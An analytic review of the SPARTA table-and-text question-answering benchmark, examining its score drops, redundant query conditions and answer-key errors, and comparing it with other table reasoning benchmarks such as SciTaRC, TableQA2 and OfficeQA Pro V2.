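Park and colleagues attribute the drop to weak reasoning across tables and text. But SPARTA differs from HybridQA in much more than question structure, and their results suggest that the other differences matter a great deal.

The three subjects have the same mix of question shapes, yet ODYSSEY scores 54.2 on the medical questions and 24.2 on the film questions. Question shape can't explain that 30-point gap, which is about as large as the drop between the two benchmarks. Table size probably explains much of it. The medical tables have at most 200 rows, while the film tables have between 7,872 and 14,418. ODYSSEY's graph is practical for HybridQA's tables of about 16 rows but not for thousands. HProPro uses programs that can process a long table as easily as a short one, and it does better on the film questions than on the medical ones.

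HProPro also seems to lose most of its points on questions without any nesting. When Park and colleagues break down its score by type of nested query, they give an overall score of 34.5 instead of 40.4. They don't explain the difference, but 34.5 is probably the average for nested questions only. Those make up 54.5% of the benchmark, so the average for the rest would be:

(40.4 − 0.545 × 34.5) / 0.455 = 47.5

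HProPro would then score 23 points lower on SPARTA's simplest questions than on HybridQA, where most questions require two or three pieces of evidence. Depth and branching can't be the cause of this gap, because SPARTA's simplest questions have neither. The estimate is consistent with a chart of scores by shape, which includes the questions without nesting and has a scale that stops at 60.

SPARTA's answers also differ in form from HybridQA's, which are single short strings. Of the 20 SPARTA examples that Park and colleagues print, 12 have lists as answers. One asks for the birth years of players who meet four athletic conditions, and the answer is 1984, 1985, 1989, 1990 and 1997. Suppose a system finds each year independently with a probability of 0.9 and never adds a wrong one. It gets the whole list right 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but its average F1 is about 0.94. Lists therefore lower exact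 match much more than F1, and they alone explain little of a 30-point drop in F1.

Questions with several answers do hurt a system set up to give only one. On the medical questions, the reader trained on OTT-QA has a precision of 33.0 and a recall of 12.9, as we would expect if it usually gave a single answer. ODYSSEY has a milder version of this problem. Its recall is higher than its precision on HybridQA (73.5 against 69.3) but lower on SPARTA (35.5 against 43.9), so its SPARTA lists more often omit correct answers than include wrong ones.

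Both oracle systems were designed for HybridQA, where each question comes with one table. To run them on SPARTA, Park and colleagues made what they call minimal extensions. They gave HProPro a list of tables instead of one, and linked matching cells across tables in ODYSSEY's graph. A team designing a system for large linked tables would probably change more.

The size of the drop also depends on the underlying model, and here the better model has the larger drop. With GPT-3.5-turbo, HProPro scores 25.3 on HybridQA and 20.3 on SPARTA, a difference of 5 points. Using GPT-5 instead adds 45 points on HybridQA but only 20 on SPARTA, so the gap grows to 30 points.

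Park and colleagues report no test of a general-purpose agent, meaning a model that can decide for itself when to query a database, search the text or check its work. *Agentic DAG-Orchestrated Planner Framework for Multi-Modal, Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that plans its steps over a database and a separate store of text, but evaluates it on HybridQA rather than SPARTA. GPT-5 is also out of date. Gu and colleagues had already tested GPT-5.4 on Omanic, and no later paper seems to have reported scores on SPARTA. The score of 40.4 comes from a 2024 system running on a 2025 model, so it is poor evidence about what current models can do.

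SPARTA, unlike HybridQA, also has no human score for comparison. Nobody could answer the question about tall centers by reading thousands of game reports, though a person with the underlying database could answer it in a minute.

### Comparing questions within SPARTA

Comparisons between groups of SPARTA questions avoid many of these problems. The system, model, databases and scoring stay the same, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the questions.

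Park and colleagues start with questions of depth 1 and breadth 1, which have one nested query, and make them either deeper or broader. At depth 3, F1 falls by 47.2% for HProPro and 49.9% for ODYSSEY, relative to their scores on the starting questions. At breadth 3, it falls by 25.2% and 27.5%.

The systems score about 30% lower on chains of depth 3 than on stars of breadth 3. Both consist of four queries, so the number of queries can't explain the difference. A system can work on each branch of a star separately, but a mistake in the innermost query of a chain affects every query that depends on it.

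If each additional query multiplies the score by a constant, going from one nested query to three multiplies it by that constant twice. HProPro keeps 52.8% of its score when the extra queries form a chain, which is a factor of √0.528 ≈ 0.73 per query. It keeps 74.8% when they form a star, or 0.86 per query. F1 doesn't behave this simply, but by this estimate each extra level lowers HProPro's score about twice as much as each extra branch.

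This result also complicates the criticism that HybridQA's questions rarely branch, because branching was the easier kind of complexity for both systems.

Some differences between the chains and stars remain. The paper doesn't give the mix of operations for each shape, so the chains may contain more averages and maximums. Scoring may also favor stars. A system that overlooks one branch of a star usually earns partial credit, because its list is too long but contains the right names. A system that gets the first step of a chain wrong may return an entirely different list. Stars are also easier to express in English, since "who won this award and earned that much" is easier to follow than one comparison inside another.

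### Operations and nesting types

The results for particular operations are less clear. Park and colleagues say that each system scores markedly below its average on questions with aggregation, grouping or ordering, but in some cases this isn't true.

| Kind of question | ODYSSEY with GPT-5 | HProPro with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 35.6 | 40.4 |
| Aggregation | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| Grouping | 35.4 | 27.1 |
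| Ordering | 31.2 | 21.4 |

ODYSSEY does as well on grouping as on everything else, and HProPro loses only 3 points on aggregation. HProPro does worst on ordering, which is odd because it writes programs, and sorting a list takes one line of code. Ties may partly explain this. If a question asks for the five tallest players and three of them share fifth place, the database keeps whichever row it reaches first, and a program that keeps another one loses credit.

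By type of nested query, HProPro scores 40.0 on type N, 33.7 on type A, 30.8 on type J and 25.6 on type JA. This looks like a steady decline as the inner query becomes harder. But some of the type J queries have that label for a reason that no reader of the question could notice. One example asks for films with the actor Vincent D'Onofrio, and its inner query looks like this:

`title IN (SELECT movie_title FROM roles WHERE name = 'Vincent D Onofrio' AND movie_title = title)`

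The last condition refers to the outer row, which makes the query type J. But IN already requires the two titles to match, so the condition changes nothing, and the question in English is an ordinary type N lookup. The only other type J query among the 20 printed examples has the same flaw, probably because Park and colleagues instruct the model to add such a condition to an existing inner query. If many type J questions are like these two, the lower scores on them don't show that systems struggle with steps that depend on the outer row.

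Scores on questions with negation (28.7) and number ranges (32.9) are also below the overall average of 40.4, which Park and colleagues use as the comparison. But if nested questions average 34.5 and most range questions are nested, ranges add little difficulty of their own.

### Questions with and without text

The comparison most directly relevant to cross-modal reasoning is between questions that need only tables and questions that need both tables and text. HProPro's F1 falls from 45.2 on the first kind to 16.3 on the second, a relative loss of 63.9%, while ODYSSEY's falls from 39.2 to 28.6, a loss of 27%. Park and colleagues mistakenly give ODYSSEY's loss as 23.0% and call it steeper than HProPro's, although it is much smaller.

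The two groups differ in more than their use of text. In the printed examples, a query reaches a second table only by nesting, so every cross-modal question is nested, while the table-only group can include simple lookups. Unless the team matched the groups for query structure, which SPARTA does not report, some of the loss comes from nesting.

Nesting can't explain all of HProPro's drop on cross-modal questions, because the system scores 16.3 on them and 25.6 on type JA, the hardest kind of nesting. Needing text must make questions much harder for HProPro, which has to extract facts from passages before its program can use them. Nesting could explain most of ODYSSEY's drop, which is only 10.6 points.

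Even HProPro's result may reflect the amount of text rather than poor reading, since a cross-modal question about rebounds may require facts from hundreds of reports. An error analysis by Park and colleagues also suggests this. Of 100 errors in the oracle setting, 48 came from missing relevant data and 18 from misreading. In one misreading, a report said that the Nuggets had held Sacramento to 37 percent shooting, and the system attributed that figure to the Nuggets. Only 13 of the errors came from failing at an operation such as counting.

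### How much of SPARTA is cross-modal

A large part of SPARTA isn't cross-modal, so the headline average of 40.4 doesn't measure cross-modal reasoning alone. If questions without nesting always use a single table, as they do in all seven printed examples, at least 45.5% of the benchmark needs only tables or only text. One such question is "In which movies did Riteish Deshmukh act?" Some nested questions also need only tables, such as one that requires looking up first-round draft picks and then their salaries. Ten of the 20 printed examples are cross-modal.

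That count depends on knowing which facts appear as text. POSTECH, the university where SPARTA was developed, marks the players' game statistics as text in one example on its page *About SPARTA*. For films and the hospital, the published average table sizes fit only one division of the facts between tables and text. The film tables hold genres, ratings and general details, so the text has to cover actors, directors and other names. The medical text covers patients and doctors.

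Park and colleagues included these uni-modal questions on purpose. Each record lists the tables behind its answer, so a tester can pick out the cross-modal questions and score them separately. The design has an advantage over HybridQA on those questions because the team kept the facts in the text separate from the facts in the tables. This should prevent redundant modality, the most common fault they had found in HybridQA.

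SPARTA's text is a weaker test of reading than HybridQA's passages. In two of the three subjects it comes from templates, so the same kind of fact always appears in the same wording, and a short program could turn it back into a table. The medical text also describes only 50 patients and 10 doctors, so a current model could read all of it at once, which may be another reason for ODYSSEY's high score there.

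### Conditions that do nothing

A query can have three levels without requiring three steps of reasoning. The question about tall centers has depth 2 because a reader must first find the average height of the point guards. But that average is 73.9 inches, or about 6 feet 2, and almost every center in the league is taller. A system that ignores the comparison and lists all centers with more than 8 rebounds will get the same answer.

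Five of the 13 nested examples contain a condition that makes no difference, or hardly any:

- The question about tall centers.
- A question about films with Vincent D'Onofrio that excludes *Kolonya Cumhuriyeti*, a Turkish comedy in which he doesn't appear.
- A question about films by the Indian director Vivek Athreya that leaves out any with the British actor Matt Smith.
- A question about Lakers centers who earn more than the highest-paid Suns player and also more than $20 million. Whichever limit is lower has no effect.
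- A question about teams that scored more than two different maximums, where again only the higher one counts.

Park and colleagues criticize template-based methods for this kind of fault. Their example is a query for players who were not born in Chicago or not born in Dallas, which matches every player. Their method catches conditions that exclude every row, but it misses conditions like this one that exclude no rows.

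These redundant conditions let a system skip a step, like the redundant details in HotpotQA questions. But they only give a system like HProPro, which translates every clause into code, another chance to make a mistake. SPARTA comes with its queries, so anyone could find the redundant conditions automatically by deleting one condition at a time, rerunning the query and checking whether the answer changes.

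The conditions also make some questions sound contrived. One asks for male patients whose payments exceed "the average failed payments greater than 2500". Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and three graduate students rate how natural the queries were from 1 to 5. The students rated the nested queries 118% higher for overall naturalness than queries made by filling templates with random values. The template queries must therefore have averaged 2.3 or less, which is a low baseline. The raters judged the SQL, not the English questions, and nobody rated HybridQA's questions for comparison.

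### Errors in the answer key

Park and colleagues checked a sample of 100 SPARTA questions for three kinds of fault and found none. That is a good result, but up to about 100 of the 3,390 questions could still have such faults. If 3% of all the questions were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

Other kinds of fault could be more common. Two of SPARTA's 20 printed examples have a query that doesn't match the question, which Jin and colleagues would count as an error. One is the Celtics question, whose query leaves out the Finals that the Celtics lost. The other is about male patients who "have made payments" above a certain amount, but its query checks only the amount of each bill, not whether the patient paid it. These examples aren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate, but the graduate students' 27-second checks evidently missed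 some mismatches.

The databases also contain errors. One question asks for centers who were drafted in the first round and later won the award for best defensive player. The recorded answer includes Ben Wallace, but no team drafted him, so the source table must be wrong. This does little harm in the oracle setting, because the system sees the same table. A model that relied on its memory would correctly leave Wallace out and lose credit for it.

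Mismatches between the game reports and the rows made from them are more serious. ROTOWIRE, the source of the reports, pairs each one with tables of statistics. The original tables included many statistics that the reports never mention. *Text-to-Table* (2021) describes a version without them. Park and colleagues say that *Text-to-Table* verified the tables and that this guarantees "perfect alignment" with the text. SPARTA seems to use this reduced version, since it has about seven players per game, far fewer than actually play.

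Ahuja, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *Map&Make*, checked every example in that version's test set by hand and found many discrepancies. In the player tables, they counted 7,310 cells that the text didn't support and 1,752 cases of missing information. In the team tables, the counts were 613 and 1,137. These counts cover only the test set and can't be converted into an error rate for SPARTA's answers, but they contradict the claim of perfect alignment.

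Both kinds of discrepancy lower a careful reader's score. If a row gives Al Horford 14 rebounds in a game but the report never mentions them, the recorded answer may include his name even though nobody could find it from the text. If a report mentions a center's 10 rebounds but the table omits them, a system that correctly names him may be marked wrong.

### How SPARTA can understate ability

Errors like these have a larger effect on the conclusions people draw when a benchmark is hard. If a system scores 40, benchmark errors may account for some of the other 60%, though it is natural to blame the system for all of it. The text-to-SQL system CHESS gained 19 points when Jin and colleagues corrected the benchmark.

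Unclear wording may have contributed to two of the failures that Park and colleagues present as reasoning errors. The first question is about players who weigh less than 180 pounds, and excludes anyone on record as a "Center with height greater than 90, born after 1970, and drafted '9th overall'". HProPro excluded the tall centers but then kept only players who were born after 1970 and drafted ninth. This is a mistake, because the exclusion covers all three conditions. But a center over 7 feet 6 who weighs less than 180 pounds would be extraordinary, so the exclusion has no purpose, and a reader who looks for one may well misread the sentence.

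The second question asks about teams whose arenas hold more people than the largest arena of any team founded before 1970. It adds other conditions, including a capacity below 21,711, but doesn't make clear whether they apply to the older teams or to the teams it asks about. Park and colleagues apply the limit to the older teams when they explain the correct answer, but they describe HProPro's mistake as a failure to apply it to the teams the question asks about. Since they read the question both ways themselves, it is hard to fault a system for choosing one of those readings.

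SPARTA's error analysis has no category for faulty questions. It attributes 18 of the 100 oracle errors to the system misunderstanding the question. In one of them, the system included players listed at both point guard and another position. SPARTA's query returns only players whose sole listed position is point guard, but most basketball fans would count the others too. If all 18 errors were reasonable readings, a system that scored 30 EM should have scored about 13 points higher. That is an upper limit, because other errors in the category, such as leaving out a condition, are clearly the system's fault.

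Clumsy phrasing doesn't seem to be a major cause of failure. When people reworded 100 questions without changing their meaning or answers, HProPro's F1 barely changed, from 45.22 to 45.02. If awkward English had caused many of the failures, the score should have risen. However, some answers may have improved while others got worse, and the rewording left pointless conditions in the questions.

The missing evidence on SPARTA would be easy to collect. A tester could give a system the rows made from the reports instead of the reports, and let it query all the tables with SQL. If a current model then scored close to 100, its failures on the standard version would come from finding and reading the text. If it still failed on many questions, the tester could check each of those queries to see whether the model or the question was wrong.

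## Other test designs and how current models score on them

Park and colleagues controlled the shape of SPARTA's questions, but this left the benchmark with contrived conditions and partly artificial text. Other teams have addressed different weaknesses in table-text benchmarks, usually introducing new ones. Several have also tested models newer than GPT-5.

### Rewriting financial questions to stand alone

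The reworded financial questions used in the closed-book tests come from T²-RAGBench, which also tests whether a system can find the right report by making it search 7,318 documents taken from company reports. Strich and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite 23,088 questions from FinQA, TAT-DQA and ConvFinQA, a conversational version of FinQA, and kept the recorded answers. One of the original FinQA questions, "what is the growth rate in net revenue from 2010 to 2011?", does not name the company.

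The rewritten example question is about the percentage change in "Entergy's net revenue", but the table it is based on belongs to Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary whose net revenue fell 15.1%, from $1,043.7 million to $886.2 million. The parent company discusses its own results separately, so a system that takes the question literally will look at the wrong company's results. The new question also mentions tax settlement sharing and retail electric prices, which are rows in the table. A word-matching search can use those clues, but a real user who hadn't seen the table wouldn't supply them.

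Strich and colleagues reviewed 1,583 wrong answers that models gave when they had the right document. About 6% came from faulty rewriting, usually because the new question asked for a percentage and the original asked for an amount. About 5% came from unclear original questions. Models got roughly 27% of the questions wrong in this setting, so these faults lowered their scores by about 3 points. The review would miss faulty questions where a model's answer happened to match the recorded one.

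In 2025, Llama 3.3 70B answered 72.7% of the questions correctly when given the right document and 40.9% when using the best search method, which put the right document in its top three results only 49.4% of the time. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 with a "metadata-aware" word-matching search reached 73.7%, according to the leaderboard that Strich and colleagues maintain. That is about as well as the 2025 models did when given the right document.

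Much of that gain probably comes from better search. The leaderboard's search measure gives a question 1 point if the right document ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise. On FinQA, GPT-5.4's search averaged 90.3 out of 100, compared with 40.0 for the 2025 method. If "metadata" means company names and years, the rewriting made this possible by putting those details in the questions.

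Finding the document may no longer be the main obstacle on FinQA. A June 2026 entry, an agent called haiku.rag, scored 75.3 on the search measure and answered 74.2% of the FinQA questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 15 points higher on search but answered only 76.1% correctly. The two systems may differ in other ways, and the leaderboard has no score for GPT-5.4 when it is given the right document, so the remaining errors could come from calculation, search or wrong answers in FinQA's answer key.

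T²-RAGBench is a better test of search than of multi-step reasoning. Strich and colleagues print six sample questions, of which four require copying a single number and none requires both the table and the text.

### Expert questions about scientific tables

*SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer but longer questions. Its 371 questions are about tables in recent research papers, mostly on AI. Each writer chose one to three tables, and two other people verified every question. The writers also recorded a plan for reaching each answer, with instructions such as "select", "compute" and "loop". The plans average 9.8 instructions, and the longest has 27.

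One question uses a table of speech and text models' accuracy at answering questions in eight languages. The reader must find which language is hardest for Qwen2-Audio, and for which models a different language is hardest. The recorded plan is to average Qwen2-Audio's accuracy over four tasks for each language, then do the same for every other model. Qwen2-Audio's lowest average is for Korean, at 7.55. The recorded answer lists two exceptions, GPT-4o-mini-Audio (Cantonese) and GPT-4o-mini (Russian).

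By the same method, the table contains a third exception, a system called LLM-SQA, which averages 27.35 on Cantonese and 38.5 on Korean. Either the question writer didn't count it as a model or the recorded answer is incomplete. The question also omits the instruction to average over tasks. Questions written by experts and reviewed twice can still have the faults that Park and colleagues found in older benchmarks.

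Exact match is almost useless for answers this long. GPT-5 scored 22.1% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.7% by exact match, but both scored 76.8%, the highest result, when Llama 3.3 70B judged whether their answers meant the same as the recorded ones. Under the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, scored 73.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.0%. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with human ratings of GPT-4o's answers 97.6% of the time. With 371 questions, each judged score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

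Wang and colleagues examined 98 of DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong answers and classified each by the first mistake the model couldn't recover from. It had misunderstood the question or the table in 73% of them, miscalculated in 17%, picked the wrong cells in 7% and lost track of an earlier result in 3%. As in SPARTA's error analysis, no category covers faulty questions, so some of the misunderstandings may have been reasonable readings of such questions.

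If misunderstanding is the main problem, a correct plan should help a lot. Wang and colleagues tested this with four models that anyone can download.

| Model | No separate plan | Model's own plan | Recorded plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% |

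Even with the recorded plan, every model failed on more than half of the questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that carrying out a plan is a bigger obstacle than making one. That is plausible for these four models, but they are much weaker than DeepSeek-V3.2, the source of the 73% figure. The team didn't give plans to any of the leading models. The plans also use an unfamiliar notation that leaves many intermediate results unnamed, so some failures may come from misreading the plan.

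Long plans do lower stronger models' accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's was 13.4% lower on questions with long plans, but only 2.6% lower on those with many loops and conditions. SciTaRC therefore covers a part of reasoning that HybridQA mostly leaves out. It isn't a cross-modal benchmark, though, because its writers made every question answerable from the tables and their captions.

### Splitting tables and joining questions

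Zou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, built the MultiTableQA benchmark to get questions that need several tables without paying people to write them. They divided about 20,000 tables from HybridQA and three other datasets into 60,000 smaller ones, then joined existing questions about the same table with words such as "AND" or "Furthermore" to produce 25,000 questions. This method is cheap and keeps human-written questions and answers, including any errors in them.

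How much reasoning a split adds depends on whether it divides the table by columns or by rows. Suppose the flag-bearer table is split by columns, with years and names in one part and years and genders in the other. Answering "Which flag bearers were women?" then requires the extra step of matching the two parts by year. If the table is split by rows, answering "Who carried the flag in 2016?" only requires finding the part that contains 2016.

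Joining questions can lower scores without requiring deeper reasoning. For example, "Who carried the flag in 2012 AND who carried it in 2016?" requires two lookups, neither of which depends on the other. If a system gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, joining them lowers its exact-match score from 70% to 49%.

Zou and colleagues say that all their tasks require reasoning across tables, but they left some of the tables whole and report no test in which they withheld one part of a split table. They also use "multi-hop" for questions whose answers lie in several cells, whether or not one step depends on another. GPT-4o, given the top 50 search results, had the best exact-match score on these questions, 49.6. The search was only 72.7% accurate, so missing tables probably explain many of the failures. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models.

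### Reading tables from biology papers

TableQA2, part of the *LABBench2* collection of biology research tasks (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), tests reading a table separately from finding it. People with or working toward doctorates wrote its 100 questions about tables in papers, and each question comes in three versions. For example, if a question asks which drug dose shrank tumors most, the model gets an image of the dose table in the first version, the whole paper in the second, and only the question in the third, where it has to find the paper itself.

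The question writers had to make sure that nobody could answer the question from any other source, including the rest of the same paper, and reviewers checked this. This rule should prevent the redundancy in Wikipedia that weakens HybridQA. But it works only if people notice every other way to find the answer, and Laurent and colleagues don't report testing the questions with the table removed from the paper. The rule also excludes cross-modal questions, unless the necessary text is in the table itself.

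The best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard are 0.95 with the image, 0.88 with the paper and 0.70 with only the question. Since the three versions use the same questions about the same tables, most of the 25-point drop must come from finding the paper and the table in it. Different models lead in each version, so the drop for any one model may be somewhat larger or smaller.

Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* page shows Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 0.88 in early 2026 when given the whole paper. GPT-5.2's score of 0.84 is within the margin of error of theirs, which is about 6 points for 100 questions. Tools, mainly web search and running code, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.81 to 0.88 but made no difference to Gemini's, and GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly worse with them (0.80 instead of 0.82). These models can clearly read a table in a long document, but a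 question about a single table is weak evidence about their ability to connect several sources.

### Agents working through large archives

Databricks, a data software company, has built a series of agent benchmarks on US Treasury documents. The company's *Introducing OfficeQA* reports that people averaged 50 minutes per question on a sample of the first benchmark and spent most of that time finding the information.

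*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) describes the harder part of the OfficeQA benchmark, which has 133 questions over 89,000 pages of text and tables. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web search, so the questions clearly require the documents. Agents using these models averaged 34.1% with the documents. Databricks had classed a question as hard if at least one of two earlier agents got it wrong, which probably lowers the scores of similar agents.

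A mid-2026 successor, OfficeQA Pro V2, has 90 questions about 120,000 pages of government accounts from 1793 to 2024. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, an agent wrote each question from a randomly chosen period, topic and analytical method. Other agents then tried to solve it, and people reviewed the questions that passed this step. Each answer draws on 6.7 documents on average and 24 at most.

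One question asks for the average yearly increase in Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994, which the agent must estimate by fitting a straight line to five annual figures. The calculation takes one line of code, but finding the right figures is harder because the recorded answer uses revised values from later reports. The question asks only for "reported" spending, so an agent that uses the first published values follows the wording but gets no credit. Databricks lists mistakes about revised figures among the main remaining causes of failure, but some of these may be reasonable readings of the question.

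| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four leading models in their makers' own agent programs (average) | 37.5% |
| Eleven university teams in a competition (average) | 41.1% |
| The same four models in Databricks' Genie agent (average) | 52.8% |
| Winning university team | 63.3% |

The four models are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest named models with scores on any benchmark in this section. Claude Fable 5 gained 14.4 points when it moved to Genie, a 32% relative gain that implies a rise from about 46% to 60%. Genie works from documents that a separate program has already converted into clean text and tables. In the standard setup, the model kept trying to convert them itself, at an average cost of $37 per attempt. The model's reasoning ability didn't change, so the setup accounted for at least 14 of the points it had lost. Databricks sells Genie, so it has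 an interest in this comparison, but the winning university team's score also shows how much the setup matters.

In a more extreme example, *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reports that two agents designed for earlier table tasks scored close to zero on its messy real-world tables, and it excludes them from the comparison. SPARTA's scores may be low partly for the same reason.

Scores can be much higher when the data is easier to search. In *SynthCorp* (2026), three reasoning models averaged 54.6%, 76.6% and 86.6% on 256 tasks when they could search tables and documents, consult a glossary and run SQL queries. In at least one of the test databases, the tables are short enough for a model to read all of them at once, so finding evidence is far easier than in two centuries of scanned accounts.

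### Whether tools remove the difficulty of depth and aggregation

Once a system has the right rows in a clean table, it can count, average or sort them with a line or two of code. Code also makes chains of steps easier, because a program can store each result for the next step. Without code, models can fail on even short chains. *Era by Eon* (2026) describes a test in which nine models could look up a company's records but could not run programs. On average, 92.6% of their attempts were correct when a question only required selecting records by a condition, but 3.7% were correct when it required a chain of several lookups.

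Writing code doesn't always help. On SciTaRC, DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode scored 69.3% when it explained its steps in words and 36.1% when it had to write a program. The tables were in the papers' raw typesetting code, which is easy for a program to parse incorrectly, and the model had to write the whole program in one attempt. An agent that can run part of a program, notice an error and fix it has a much better chance of answering correctly.

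The SynthCorp scores suggest that good tools remove much of the difficulty for the best models, but its questions may be easier than SPARTA's. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give one current model the same table-text questions with and without code and compare the results at each depth.

Several error analyses suggest that models now struggle mainly with finding and interpreting evidence. In SPARTA, missing data caused far more errors than failed operations did. In SciTaRC, misunderstandings outnumbered miscalculations by more than four to one. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped models find papers, but that models still had difficulty extracting information from figures, supplementary files and databases. In T²-RAGBench, by contrast, most of the errors that two models made with the right document were arithmetic slips, misread values or unnecessary reasoning.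 Those models, both from 2025 or earlier, had no tools.

Interpretation errors can become a larger share of all errors without models getting worse at interpretation. Suppose a model makes 20 calculation errors and 20 interpretation errors, and using code eliminates 16 of the calculation errors. Interpretation errors now make up 20 of the remaining 24, or 83% instead of 50%, although there are no more of them than before.

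Interpretation errors are also the hardest to blame on the model. The benchmarks' creators chose to print the questions about Entergy, speech models and Medicare as examples, and in each case a careful reader could reach a different answer from the recorded one. As tools reduce the other errors, unclear questions will account for a larger share of the points models still lose.

### The designs compared

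The table includes three designs from earlier sections. An empty cell means that nobody seems to have tested that property.

| Design | Correct labels | Every step needed | Range of reasoning | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten financial questions (T²-RAGBench) | Old answers kept; some rewriting errors | Document needed; table and text not tested separately | Mostly lookups and short calculations | Real reports; questions contain unrealistic clues |
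| Expert questions on scientific tables (SciTaRC) | Two reviewers; one printed answer looks incomplete | | Long calculations, loops and conditions; tables only | Real papers and tables |
| Split tables and joined questions (MultiTableQA) | | | Lookups and fact checks, often independent | Artificial splits and joins |
| Tables in biology papers (TableQA2) | Several rounds of expert review | Reviewers checked that the table was needed | One table per question | Close to looking up a result in a paper |
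| Agents over archives (OfficeQA Pro V2) | Checked by agents and people; some unclear wording | Documents needed; single steps not tested | Many documents, statistics and forecasts | Real archive; some contrived questions |
| Questions from database queries (SPARTA) | No faults in its creators' sample; mismatches in printed examples | Some conditions change nothing | Chains, branches, counting and grouping | Contrived conditions; much templated text |
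| Linked single-step questions (MuSiQue) | Small check of which questions are answerable | Current models often succeed with a passage missing | Two to four steps; text only | |
| Corrected older datasets | Better than the originals, with some new errors | | Same as the originals | Clearer than many real questions |
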